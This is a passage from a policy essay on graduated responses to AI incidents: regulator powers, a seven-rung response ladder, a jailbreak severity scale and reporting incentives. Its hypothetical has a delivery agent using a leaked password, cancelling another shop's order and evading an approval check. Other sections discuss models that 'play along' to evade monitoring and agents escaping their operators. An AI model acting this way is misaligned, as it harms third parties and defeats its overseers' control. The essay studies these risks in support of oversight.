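California's DMV has a more complete ladder. In August 2023, it needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet. The DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) proposed letting the department impose such limits itself when an incident doesn't justify a full suspension.

The California DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The provisions on emergencies have been in force since 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records. Since then, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's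 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

After an incident, the California DMV can demand preliminary information and then a fuller account, for which the 2025 proposal allowed 10 business days. If the DMV finds a problem, its *Adopted Regulatory Text* lets it reduce the number of cars or restrict the area, roads, weather, or hours in which they operate. It can also require a human in the car. These restrictions can take effect immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

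The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it suspends a permit. It can skip the notice for specific reasons, such as an imminent hazard or false information about safety. The second reason would probably have covered Cruise's incomplete account of its October 2023 crash. If the department suspends a permit immediately because of a federal recall, only the recalled vehicles have to stop.

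A company that asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order can have one before an ordinary suspension begins, but an immediate suspension stays in force while the company waits. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV "shall lift" the restriction once it is satisfied, but it decides what evidence is enough. The rules don't specify how bad an incident must be before the DMV reduces a company's fleet, or by how much.

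Local emergency officials can act much faster by telling a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. A similar power would be useful for AI agents. If a hospital found an agent interfering with its booking system, it could tell the developer to keep all its agents off the site during the investigation.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out

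California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of the most capable models. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million under SB 53 and $3 million for repeat violations of the RAISE Act.

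Their account of the two laws includes no power for an official to restrict or suspend a model between the report and the penalty. The penalties are for breaking the law, for instance by failing to report, so a developer that reports a serious incident on time may owe nothing.

The intermediate measures are in documents that developers write themselves. Both laws require a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company promises in its framework to disable a function after a certain kind of failure, the state can penalise the company for breaking that promise. But a company that expects to want flexibility has a reason to promise little.

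### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below combines these designs and applies to a model or agent hosted by its developer. No company or regulator has adopted it, and the time limits are examples rather than estimates from data.

| Rung | Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Extra monitoring; staff read the logs | One credible alert or report | Analyst on duty | 3 days | Staff show that the alert was harmless or the fault is gone |
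| 2. Isolate | Stop the affected sessions or accounts; revoke passwords; keep agents off the affected sites | An agent exceeds its task, or a user gets past a safeguard | Automatic system or any on-call engineer | 1 day | Staff know the cause and that no other sessions have the fault |
| 3. Slow down | Cap the agent's actions; require the user's approval for risky ones | The same fault in unrelated accounts | Head of incident response | 3 days | A fix works in tests and with a small group of users |
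| 4. Disable a function | Switch off the function for everyone | Rung 3 fails, or the damage is hard to reverse | Head of incident response, who informs the regulator | 7 days | The failure rate is below a limit set in advance |
| 5. Approved users only | Move everyone else to an older model | The fault affects several functions, or users get past the block | Chief executive or regulator | 14 days | Outside testers confirm the fix |
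| 6. Suspend | Stop the model for all users | No narrower measure would contain a serious harm | Chief executive or regulator | 3 days, renewable | The developer meets written conditions and outsiders check |
| 7. Withdraw | End the service and bar its return | Repeated repairs fail | Board, or regulator after a hearing | None | Independent reviewers approve a new version |

When a measure's time limit runs out, the decision-maker has to lift it, renew it with written reasons, or move to another rung. If nobody decides, the measure stays in place and the decision passes to someone more senior. Decision-makers may skip rungs if they write down why the skipped measures would fail.

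Most of the measures come from O'Brien and colleagues. Rung 2 is a circuit breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense. The requirement to show that a repair works before moving down a rung follows both his approach and California's. Suspension affects more people than disabling a function does, so it has a shorter time limit and should have to be justified more often.

### An incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company with 10 million users offers an agent that arranges deliveries for small shops, and users run it 2 million times a day. At 9 am on Monday, staff get the results of a check on 50,000 randomly chosen sessions from Sunday. In three of them, the agent couldn't see a supplier's delivery times, found a staff password that someone had left in the website's code, and used it to log in. In two of those sessions it only read the delivery calendar, but in the third it cancelled another shop's delivery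 to free a slot.

Three in 50,000 is 0.006%, which at 2 million sessions a day implies about 120 such break-ins daily. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 350 a day.

At hour 0, the response is at rung 2. An automatic system ends every session using the stolen passwords and blocks the agent from the three websites. Staff warn the suppliers, and one restores the cancelled delivery.

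At hour 1, the head of incident response applies rung 3 by making the agent ask for the user's approval before it logs in anywhere. The three shops have nothing obvious in common, so the fault probably isn't confined to them. She doesn't know the cause yet, but waiting to find it would probably allow five more break-ins an hour.

**At hour 4, the company moves to rung 4.** Staff check 30,000 sessions since the change and find two more break-ins. In both, the agent logged in with a short program it had written, which the approval step didn't cover. The rate is about the same as on Sunday, so the restriction has achieved little. The company now blocks all the agent's logins and form submissions at the point where its traffic leaves the company's network, so the block applies whichever tool the agent uses. Staff test it with every tool the agent has, and nothing gets through. The agent can still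 read public pages and draft orders for users to place themselves.

If 30% of sessions need a login or a form, the block disrupts 600,000 sessions a day to prevent about 120 break-ins, or 5,000 sessions for each break-in prevented. As long as the block works, a full suspension would disrupt all 2 million sessions and prevent the same 120 break-ins.

The gradual response probably allowed about 20 break-ins between hours 0 and 4 that an immediate suspension would have prevented, and nearly 60 on the high estimate. That seems acceptable if in a typical break-in an agent reads a delivery calendar, but it wouldn't be if the agent were changing patients' prescriptions.

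At hour 10, engineers trace the fault to an update from the previous Thursday, which had trained the agent to avoid coming back without an answer. They prepare to restore the previous version.

To leave rung 4, the company must be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 100,000 will involve a break-in. If *n* test sessions produce no break-ins, the 95% upper limit on the break-in rate is about 3/*n*, so the company needs 300,000 sessions without one. It runs the older version through 300,000 recorded tasks on copies of the websites.

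**At hour 30, the company de-escalates to rung 3 for some users.** None of the test sessions has failed. But a model may behave differently in a replay than in real use, so the company restores logins for only 5% of users, who run about 100,000 sessions a day. The approval step now covers programs that the agent writes. Staff count every attempt to use a stolen password, including those the approval step stops.

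By hour 102, after three days and another 300,000 sessions, the agent hasn't tried again. The company moves everyone to rung 3. It restores logins for all users but keeps the approval step, because a rate just under the limit could still mean nearly 20 attempts a day at full volume. Three days later, it drops the approval step and returns to extra monitoring.

A different finding could have justified going straight to rung 6. Suppose that at hour 2, staff discover that one session left a program on a supplier's server, and that the program is changing hospitals' medicine orders. It gets each new instruction by calling the company's model through stolen customer accounts, and staff can't distinguish its calls from ordinary requests. Blocking the agent's logins wouldn't stop a program already on the supplier's server. Limiting the model to approved users might not work either, because some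 of the stolen accounts could be theirs. Suspending the model would stop the program from getting new instructions.

One such session would be enough, however rare the fault was. If the program could switch to another company's model, suspension alone wouldn't stop it, so the supplier would also have to disconnect the server.

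## What a response ladder needs in order to work

The delivery company in the example could respond in small steps because it had records of its agent's sessions, could block logins without blocking everything else, and could go back to the previous version. Without these, it would have had to choose between leaving the agent running and switching it off. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes two abilities an operator needs: seeing what a system is doing (*observability*) and limiting part of what it does (*controllability*). An operator who can stop a system but can't see what it is doing will tend to stop too much, because they can't tell where the fault is. The institute warns that this can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension".

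If regulators use the ladder too, they and developers also need to agree on how bad an incident is. Regulators need to hear about the incident in time and have the legal power to order something milder than a ban.

### A severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its severity scale for jailbreaks. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores them on four axes.

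| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The user needs great skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
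| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Assessors may raise the level, for instance because the developer can't fix the flaw soon, but they may not lower it.

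Suppose a researcher gets a model to find an unknown flaw in the software of a popular hotel door lock. No public tool can find this flaw, and an expert thief would gain a great deal from it, so capability gain scores 4, the maximum. The technique works only on this flaw, so breadth scores 0. Anyone could use it by pasting in one paragraph, so ease of weaponisation scores high. The researcher has told only the developer, so discoverability scores 0. The total is middling, but assessors could still raise the level, since a new critical flaw in widely used software can justify doing so.

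A regulator has to repeat the scoring while a restriction is in force, because a jailbreak's severity can change even when the model doesn't. If somebody posts the jailbreak prompt on a public forum a week later, discoverability rises to the maximum. If every ordinary security scanner can find the flaw by the following year, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that exposed it then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today.

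Anthropic has an interest in how the scale works. Capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring, is also the one on which the company defended itself in June, when it argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that was right, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0. The axis is still sensible, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But it compares each model with what is already available. As all the companies release stronger models, each new jailbreak adds less, so scores may fall even though attackers are better equipped overall. It would help if someone other than the developer scored capability gain.

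The draft also doesn't attach a response to each level, and it provides no way to grade an agent that breaks its limits without being jailbroken.

### Incidents that look minor one at a time

A scale that grades one event at a time can miss harm that builds up across events, as with Grok's deepfakes. For this reason, one of the eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested is whether an incident shares a root cause with others in a set period. If it does, assessors grade the whole cluster. Each of the ten test cases ended in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Two of them, the deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached "escalate" only because of this step.

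The chatbot case relies on OpenAI's own figures, which show that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. It is often impossible to say whether any one of them would have become ill without the chatbot.

Gomez and colleagues found that California's SB 53 has no method for adding up related incidents. The EU's AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern. EU rules for banks are more practical. Banks have to add together computer failures that share a root cause, and the thresholds are measurable, such as more than 10% of users affected or a failure lasting over 24 hours.

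Harm of this kind may also be continuous, so a rule triggered by its presence would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to an abnormal change instead, as banks do when fraud losses exceed an agreed tolerance. If the 0.07% rose to 0.10% after an update to ChatGPT, over 200,000 more people would show these risk factors each week. That would be a good reason to undo the update while staff investigate, even if nobody could point to a particular incident.

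The test was small, and the people who designed the criteria also chose and graded the cases. By the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, because distress and loss of dignity are hard to quantify. Both cases escalated partly because the graders judged the combined harm to be severe. The test shows that a severity scale can underrate such harms, but not how many incidents this affects.

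### Records that survive the incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its limits. Much of the document is about evidence. According to National Law Review, operators should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected and that the agent can't access. The logs should be complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including actions that the system refused. Operators should also preserve the model's weights and its working environment, as far as an investigation needs them, because staff who retrain the model first may never see the behaviour again.

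The agencies recommend *canaries*, decoys such as a fake password that no properly working agent would touch. If an agent uses one, staff know it has left its permitted area. People should check the key facts of an incident, with help from models from a different family. The agencies also want operators to report near-misses.

Before restarting, an operator should rebuild the system from trusted copies and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. It can then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The operator's leaders record what risk remains and why they accept it.

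If the incident happened during training, the repair can make things worse. For example, if a monitor flags a model for copying an answer key and the developer simply trains the model to avoid whatever triggered the monitor, the model may learn to copy the key without being flagged. The agencies call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

These practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They may conflict with existing duties, because a company that keeps every log for an investigation may keep personal data it had promised to delete. They are mainly for developers who are training or testing agents, and The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying they apply particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. A company with a problem in a public product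 can use most of them, but the document wasn't written for an official deciding whether to restrict that product.

### Who has to report what

US law requires few near-miss reports. As Sidhu and colleagues show, a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it leads to death or injury. A developer normally has 15 days to report such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same definition. If a thief has copied a dangerous model but not yet used it, neither law therefore requires the developer to report the theft, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

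Gomez and colleagues would treat three kinds of incident as emergencies even if no one has been hurt: the theft of model weights, a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and any loss of the developer's control. They take the idea from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately.

The federal reporting process is still unfinished. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Emil Michael, who is building the force's early-warning system, described progress on national reporting standards. Until those standards exist, developers have to guess what counts as prompt notification.

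The EU has gone furthest on incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the US and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting deadline and a consequence for failing to report, two of them European. Since this year's amendments to the AI Act, some companies report directly to the Commission's AI Office instead of through a member state, which should save time when an incident affects several countries.

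A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false police tip, and a 24-hour deadline of this kind would not have shortened that delay. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents. A regulator therefore also needs to require a minimum of monitoring or collect reports from other people. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system like those for reporting side effects of medicines, which would take reports from a model's users as well as its developer.

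### Why companies may keep quiet

A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that such a report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident.

Fear of a suspension also discourages reporting. Suppose an agent almost sends out thousands of medical records, and its developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that outsiders will learn of it. If they do, lawsuits and lost customers will cost $100 million, so keeping quiet has an expected cost of $10 million. If the company reports the near-miss, it expects a one in four chance of a suspension costing $60 million, or $15 million on average, so it is better off keeping quiet. But if the regulator has promised that a promptly reported near-miss will normally lead to nothing worse than a restriction costing $4 million,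 reporting is cheaper. A ladder can therefore improve the reporting it depends on, as long as companies believe the regulator will keep to it. The promise can't be absolute, because some near-misses reveal a danger that only a suspension would contain.

It is unclear how much reporting this fear suppresses. According to CNA, AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Either fear or slow detection could explain these delays.

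GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly, according to Hoefer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near-misses. It also suggests public support for independent incident databases, which would help check companies' reports.

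Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. EU law requires the reporting of certain safety events and invites reports of others. It also requires names to be removed from the reports and supports a "just culture", in which people can be punished for gross negligence but not for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites this law as evidence that a duty to report is compatible with protecting the person who reports. This evidence is limited, since it doesn't show how many more reports the protection brings in. Aviation's reporting culture also didn't stop Boeing from withholding a test pilot's result from the FAA.

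Aviation's incident reporting is hard to copy for AI for two reasons. It mostly protects individual pilots and engineers, whereas an AI company worries about its own liability. Removing names also works best when many organisations file similar reports. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a report about a long-running agent that escaped its sandbox may identify the company even without naming it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests reports with fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover many cases. The public could see these reports, while investigators and courts got more detail. However, other developers would learn less from broader categories.

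### The November proposal on liability

Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force took a step towards such relief in November by encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. The statement he quotes refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

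Accounts differ on whom this is for. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* ("US recommendation for AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents"), which relays a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who described a 12-month limit on liability, possibly to be extended, to get AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA describes the options as a way to get critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward. The quoted words fit a company that was attacked much better than one whose agent did the attacking. If that reading is right, a bank that an agent broke into would benefit, but the agent's developer might not, even though the developer has the logs.

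There are several objections to this kind of relief. It gives companies less reason to improve their defences, and a company that neglected basic security could blame AI for almost any break-in. The recommendation is addressed to government agencies, so customers could presumably still sue. Twelve months is also so short that a company can't know today whether the relief will still apply when investigators finish with its report.

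It would be safer to protect incident reports than to excuse the conduct they describe. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, and still punish faults it could prove by other means. Companies that delayed or lied would lose the protection. This is closer to how aviation works, and it would cover both developers and victims.

### Legal power to do less than ban

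An official who receives a good report still needs a lawful measure that fits the incident. The AI Act and California's robotaxi rules provide such measures, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. In Britain, Ofcom's powers cover what an online service does to its users, but not AI models in general.

A useful law would let officials limit a system's users, functions, volume of use or region for a fixed time. An order could also state the required result and let the developer choose the method. In June, an order that Fable 5 must not help unverified users write exploits would have let Anthropic choose among a stricter filter, identity checks and switching off part of the service. Orders of this kind are harder to enforce because somebody has to test whether the developer achieved the result.

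### Evaluators with enough access

An outside evaluator, not the developer, should judge how serious a jailbreak is. The evaluator needs the model as customers use it, to test the jailbreak; a version without safeguards, to find out what a complete bypass would unlock; and the logs, to see whether anyone has already used the technique. With only the customer version, the evaluator could confirm that the jailbreak works but not how much it matters, which was the main point of disagreement over Fable 5.

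Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model. In the US and Britain, government testers mostly depend on developers agreeing to give access, and the October practices only recommend that companies work with independent auditors. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by a group led from Beijing and Cambridge, rated the arrangements of 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. A little over 40% had fairly stable arrangements for independent verification. The ratings reflect whether arrangements exist and give little indication of how well they would work in an emergency.

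Evaluators who start negotiating access after an incident will probably be too late to influence the first decision. Contracts, security checks and computers would have to be ready beforehand, as would a few people who can drop their other work.

### Being able to restrict part of a system

Anthropic's controls for Fable 5 are an example of restricting a model by function. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. They are intended to block *prohibited* requests, such as writing ransomware, and allow *benign* ones, such as fixing a known bug. Between these are *low-risk dual use*, such as scanning public systems, and *high-risk dual use*, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Anthropic allows many low-risk requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, which it can widen or narrow without taking the model offline.

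Security professionals make high-risk requests as part of their daily work, but Anthropic expects to block these requests for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Restricting access by nationality posed the same kind of problem in June. Reliable identity checks would make both kinds of restriction much narrower, but would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Restricting by region is easier because a service can estimate where a request comes from, but users can get around it with a virtual private network.

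A response ladder also depends on records. A hospital chatbot might look up its answers in 10,000 documents, one of which gives a wrong dose. If the system records which document each answer came from, staff can delete the faulty document and contact the people who saw the wrong dose. Otherwise they have to switch the chatbot off while they search. Only about a fifth of the countries that the World Internet Conference group rated had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

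### Why open weights remove most of the rungs

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run their own copy. The developer then has no logs to read, no accounts to close and no way to cap how often people use the model. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can remove a filter that comes with the model and can often undo the model's safety training by training it further on examples of the forbidden behaviour. Taking down the download page stops some new users but doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy.

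Some measures are still possible when the developer does not control the model. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can restrict accounts or functions much as a developer can. Governments can prosecute misuse, and the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them. But a determined attacker will avoid the hosting companies, so their restrictions work best against people who are not especially dangerous.

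The main decision therefore comes before the weights are released. A developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, apply the response ladder to any incidents there, and publish the weights after some months without a serious one. This would catch faults that users come across early, but not those that appear only after people modify the model. It would also delay the benefits of openness, such as outside research and independence from a foreign government's orders.

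Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so theft should trigger the strongest measures even when nobody has been hurt. A jailbreak is less severe when a freely available model can already do what the jailbroken one does. The jailbreak then adds almost no capability, so suspending the jailbroken model achieves very little.

### Exit conditions, time limits and appeals

A restriction needs a condition for lifting it that the developer can meet and somebody can check. The order against Fable 5 had no such condition. The October practices offer a better starting point for incidents involving agents, because an operator can replay the incident and show that the new controls stop it.

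Even a measurable condition can mislead. Suppose the condition requires a filter to block 99% of attempts with a known jailbreak. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer closes an account after three blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has only about a 3% chance. So the condition should cover the safeguards together and specify how many attempts an attacker can make.

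If a measure has a time limit, whoever wants to extend it has to justify it. Without a limit, an official can avoid blame by never deciding, since a system that stays suspended can't cause a new incident. But if the measure lapses automatically, a developer may prefer to wait instead of repairing the fault. A short limit that can be renewed with written reasons avoids both problems, provided that a more senior person reads the reasons and sometimes refuses.

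The developer also needs somewhere to appeal. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions, though a decision normally stays in force during the review. US export-control law exempts most orders like the one against Fable 5 from the usual review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to rely mainly on constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their powers. Ordinary courts are also slow. OpenAI waited more than a year for a ruling on its fine in Italy, and a two-week suspension would be over long before that. A ladder would work better with a first review, within a few days, by someone who had no part in the order and can see the evidence. The measure could stay in force during that review, because lifting it by mistake may be harder to undo than keeping it a few days too long.

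### Rehearsal

People who have never used a response ladder will probably use it badly. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, staff were unsure whether they should end the run themselves. A drill would have revealed that uncertainty beforehand.

The October practices recommend drills. The US government held an early one in 2024, when CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that they practised sharing information and tested their response procedures. The exercise covered incidents that threaten an AI system or others connected to it, so the AI was mainly the target. Nobody seems to have rehearsed an agent attacking an unrelated company, as happened to Hugging Face two years later.

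A rehearsal should include switching off a function for a small group of users, since a control that works on paper may miss one of the ways customers reach the model. Rehearsing can also take very little effort. Gomez and colleagues found the gaps in their criteria by walking through ten cases at a desk. Exercises between countries are rarer. In the World Internet Conference assessment, 7 of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises, and 6 had them for reporting incidents and near-misses.

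### What is in place in late 2026

The EU has the most complete set of legal powers. The US has the most detailed technical guidance but much less law to back it up. China has official severity levels, but it is less clear whether a developer there could get an independent review. Britain has a capable testing institute but few powers specific to AI. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the responsible department had no central picture of AI incidents. The table leaves out selective technical controls because these depend more on the developer than on the country.

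| Requirement | US | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity scale | Industry draft for cyber jailbreaks | Deadlines depend on the harm; no general scale | None specific to AI | Four official levels for generative AI |
| Duty to report | California; New York from 2027; federal demand without stated penalties | Yes, with fines | None specific to AI | Partly, mainly for unlawful content |
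| Protection for candid reports | Proposed, apparently for attacked companies | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Unclear |
| Power to restrict without a full stop | Robotaxis in California; no general federal power | Yes, but unused by mid-September | For online services, not models in general | Yes, at least within state bodies |
| Evaluators with access | By agreement | By law | By agreement | State-linked institutes; independence unclear |
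| Exit conditions | Voluntary checks before restarting agents | Left to each order | None specific to AI | Unclear |
| Appeal | Narrow for export-control orders | Yes, but slow | Yes, in the ordinary courts | Unclear |
| Rehearsal | One federal exercise in 2024; drills recommended | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

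## When shutdown should come first

An official with all of these tools still has to decide which to use first. Under a graduated default, the official starts with the mildest measure that seems likely to work and needs a reason to start with a stricter one. The argument for this default is that stopping a system needlessly does harm, narrower measures often remove most of the risk, small reversible steps yield information, and the power to stop systems keeps its legitimacy if officials use it sparingly.

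### Do the premises hold?

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break the software that customers have built on a model, which in some industries could kill people. Other harms are harder to see. Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in their critical systems when the June order cut them off, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Attackers may have found some of those weaknesses first, but nobody knows how many.

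But the harm done by stopping a system depends on how many people rely on it and what they can use instead. An unreleased model has no customers. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few businesses can have come to need it, and the same order a year later would probably have done far more damage. An official with doubts about a new model therefore has some reason to stop it early, while few people rely on it.

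It is plausible that narrower measures often remove most of the risk, but nobody has properly tested this. The large studies of AI incidents classified the responses but did not measure how much harm they prevented. The claim is most convincing when the fault is known and can cause harm in only one way. If an agent misuses only one website, blocking its access to that website works nearly as well as switching it off. The claim is less convincing for jailbreaks, because attackers who lose one technique look for another. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts using a particular technique may therefore prevent much less than 99% of the harm.

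Narrow stops are becoming easier to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The switch blocks the credentials that the agent needs for its task. MuleSoft, which sells the switch, says that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking an agent's credentials might not be enough if the agent has already found somebody else's.

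Officials can learn from small steps because the system keeps running under changed conditions. If an agent's errors disappear once it can no longer browse the web, the fault probably involves browsing. This works only if a failure shows up quickly and does little damage, which was not true of the 737 MAX and, in Mengesha's view, may often not be true of AI.

Engineers can also learn from a stopped system by replaying its sessions and testing it on copies of websites. They lose only the evidence from real use, which they can collect when the system returns to a few users. So the need for information supports a gradual return at least as much as a gradual start.

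The premise about legitimacy puts too much weight on how often officials use a power. The Fable 5 order was the first of its kind, so overuse can't explain the reaction to it. Most critics objected to how officials made the decision. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that on 2 June President Trump had given officials 60 days to work out which models' cyber capabilities called for special treatment. They had almost certainly not finished when the order came ten days later. In a memorandum a week before the order, the president had also insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic do much the same to America's allies.

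A regulator who suspends ten products a year under published criteria may therefore keep more trust than one who suspends a single product for reasons nobody can check. Frequency still matters if many suspensions turn out to be mistakes. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

### The case for stopping first

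Some harms can't be undone. If a model gives a user workable instructions for making a contagious virus, closing the account an hour later doesn't retrieve them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. A graduated response relies on correcting mild measures after they fail, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

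The risk of irreversible harm is a very good argument for suspending a system first in a small number of incidents, but a bad one if officials apply it to every fault that might lead to disaster through a long enough chain of events. To use it, they should have to name the irreversible harm, explain how the system would cause it, and show that suspension would prevent this. Suspending a model would achieve little, for example, once dangerous instructions it had produced were on a public forum. A shutdown can also do permanent harm itself, for instance if an ambulance service loses the system that decides which calls are most urgent.

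Agents may also act faster than officials can escalate. Suppose that moving up one rung takes half an hour, and the measure that would work is four rungs up. In those two hours, an agent that acts every two seconds will take 3,600 actions, and a thousand copies of it will take 3.6 million. Gruetzemacher thinks people could lose control of some systems faster than they can make decisions at all. He describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped its operators but still depends on computers they can identify. If they spend that window on milder measures, the system may have copied itself elsewhere by the time they try to shut it down.

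The need for speed is a reason to automate the response, and an automatic response can be narrow. A bank's software can freeze one stolen card in a second without freezing every customer's account. Stopping everything makes more sense when nobody can tell which copies of the agent have the fault, or when the agents can pass work to each other, since stopping one would achieve little.

Another argument for stopping first is that officials may not know how bad the problem is. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI system might work out that it is being watched and "play along" until it can evade the monitoring. A company can also hide the severity, as Cruise did when it described its crash but left out the worst part. In either case, officials underestimate the danger and overestimate how well a restriction is working. These errors will tend to be largest where they matter most, with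 the most capable models and the least honest companies.

If a company has misled the regulator, this argument seems right. A restriction usually relies on the company's reports, and the regulator can prove that a report was false. A suspicion that the model itself is deceptive is harder to act on. If good behaviour in tests doesn't count as evidence of safety, no test can get the model reinstated, and a temporary suspension becomes permanent. Officials need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it may detect that it is being watched, such as logs of it trying to disable a monitor during ordinary use.

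People who distrust regulators have a different reason to prefer an early stop. Each step in a graduated response gives the company another decision to contest. A developer can offer a small concession whenever suspension looks likely, and a regulator that depends on the developer for information may keep accepting. After several months, the regulator may have tried several measures that were each reasonable at the time without fixing the fault.

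Deadlines for each measure would prevent some of this delay. A regulator with only a drastic power could still be captured, and companies may doubt that it will ever use that power, as the theory of the enforcement pyramid predicts. An official who can stop any product at once can also favour some companies over others. Just Security describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior American officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons. Requiring officials to explain why milder measures would fail makes favouritism harder to hide.

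Finally, a short stop is reversible. Users lose a day if officials suspend a safe system for that long, but the loss from leaving a dangerous one running may have no clear limit. On this view, the usual presumption is backwards, because leaving the system on is riskier than a one-day stop, which can be adjusted.

Shutting down first works only if the shutdown really ends after a day. The Fable 5 order had no end date and kept the model offline for more than eighteen days. An official who fears blame for a restart will always have a reason to wait longer. Stopping can also leave work half done. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy and not yet bought the new one, a sudden stop leaves the customer uninsured. But the argument for stopping first is very strong when the work is a test run that a developer can restart the next morning.

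### A rule for the choice

Much of this disagreement is about how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, and how much of it a restriction would prevent. A simple rule combines these factors. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *H* the daily loss if it is, and *r* the share of that loss that a restriction prevents. Suspension itself causes a daily loss of *S*, and restriction causes a daily loss of *C*.

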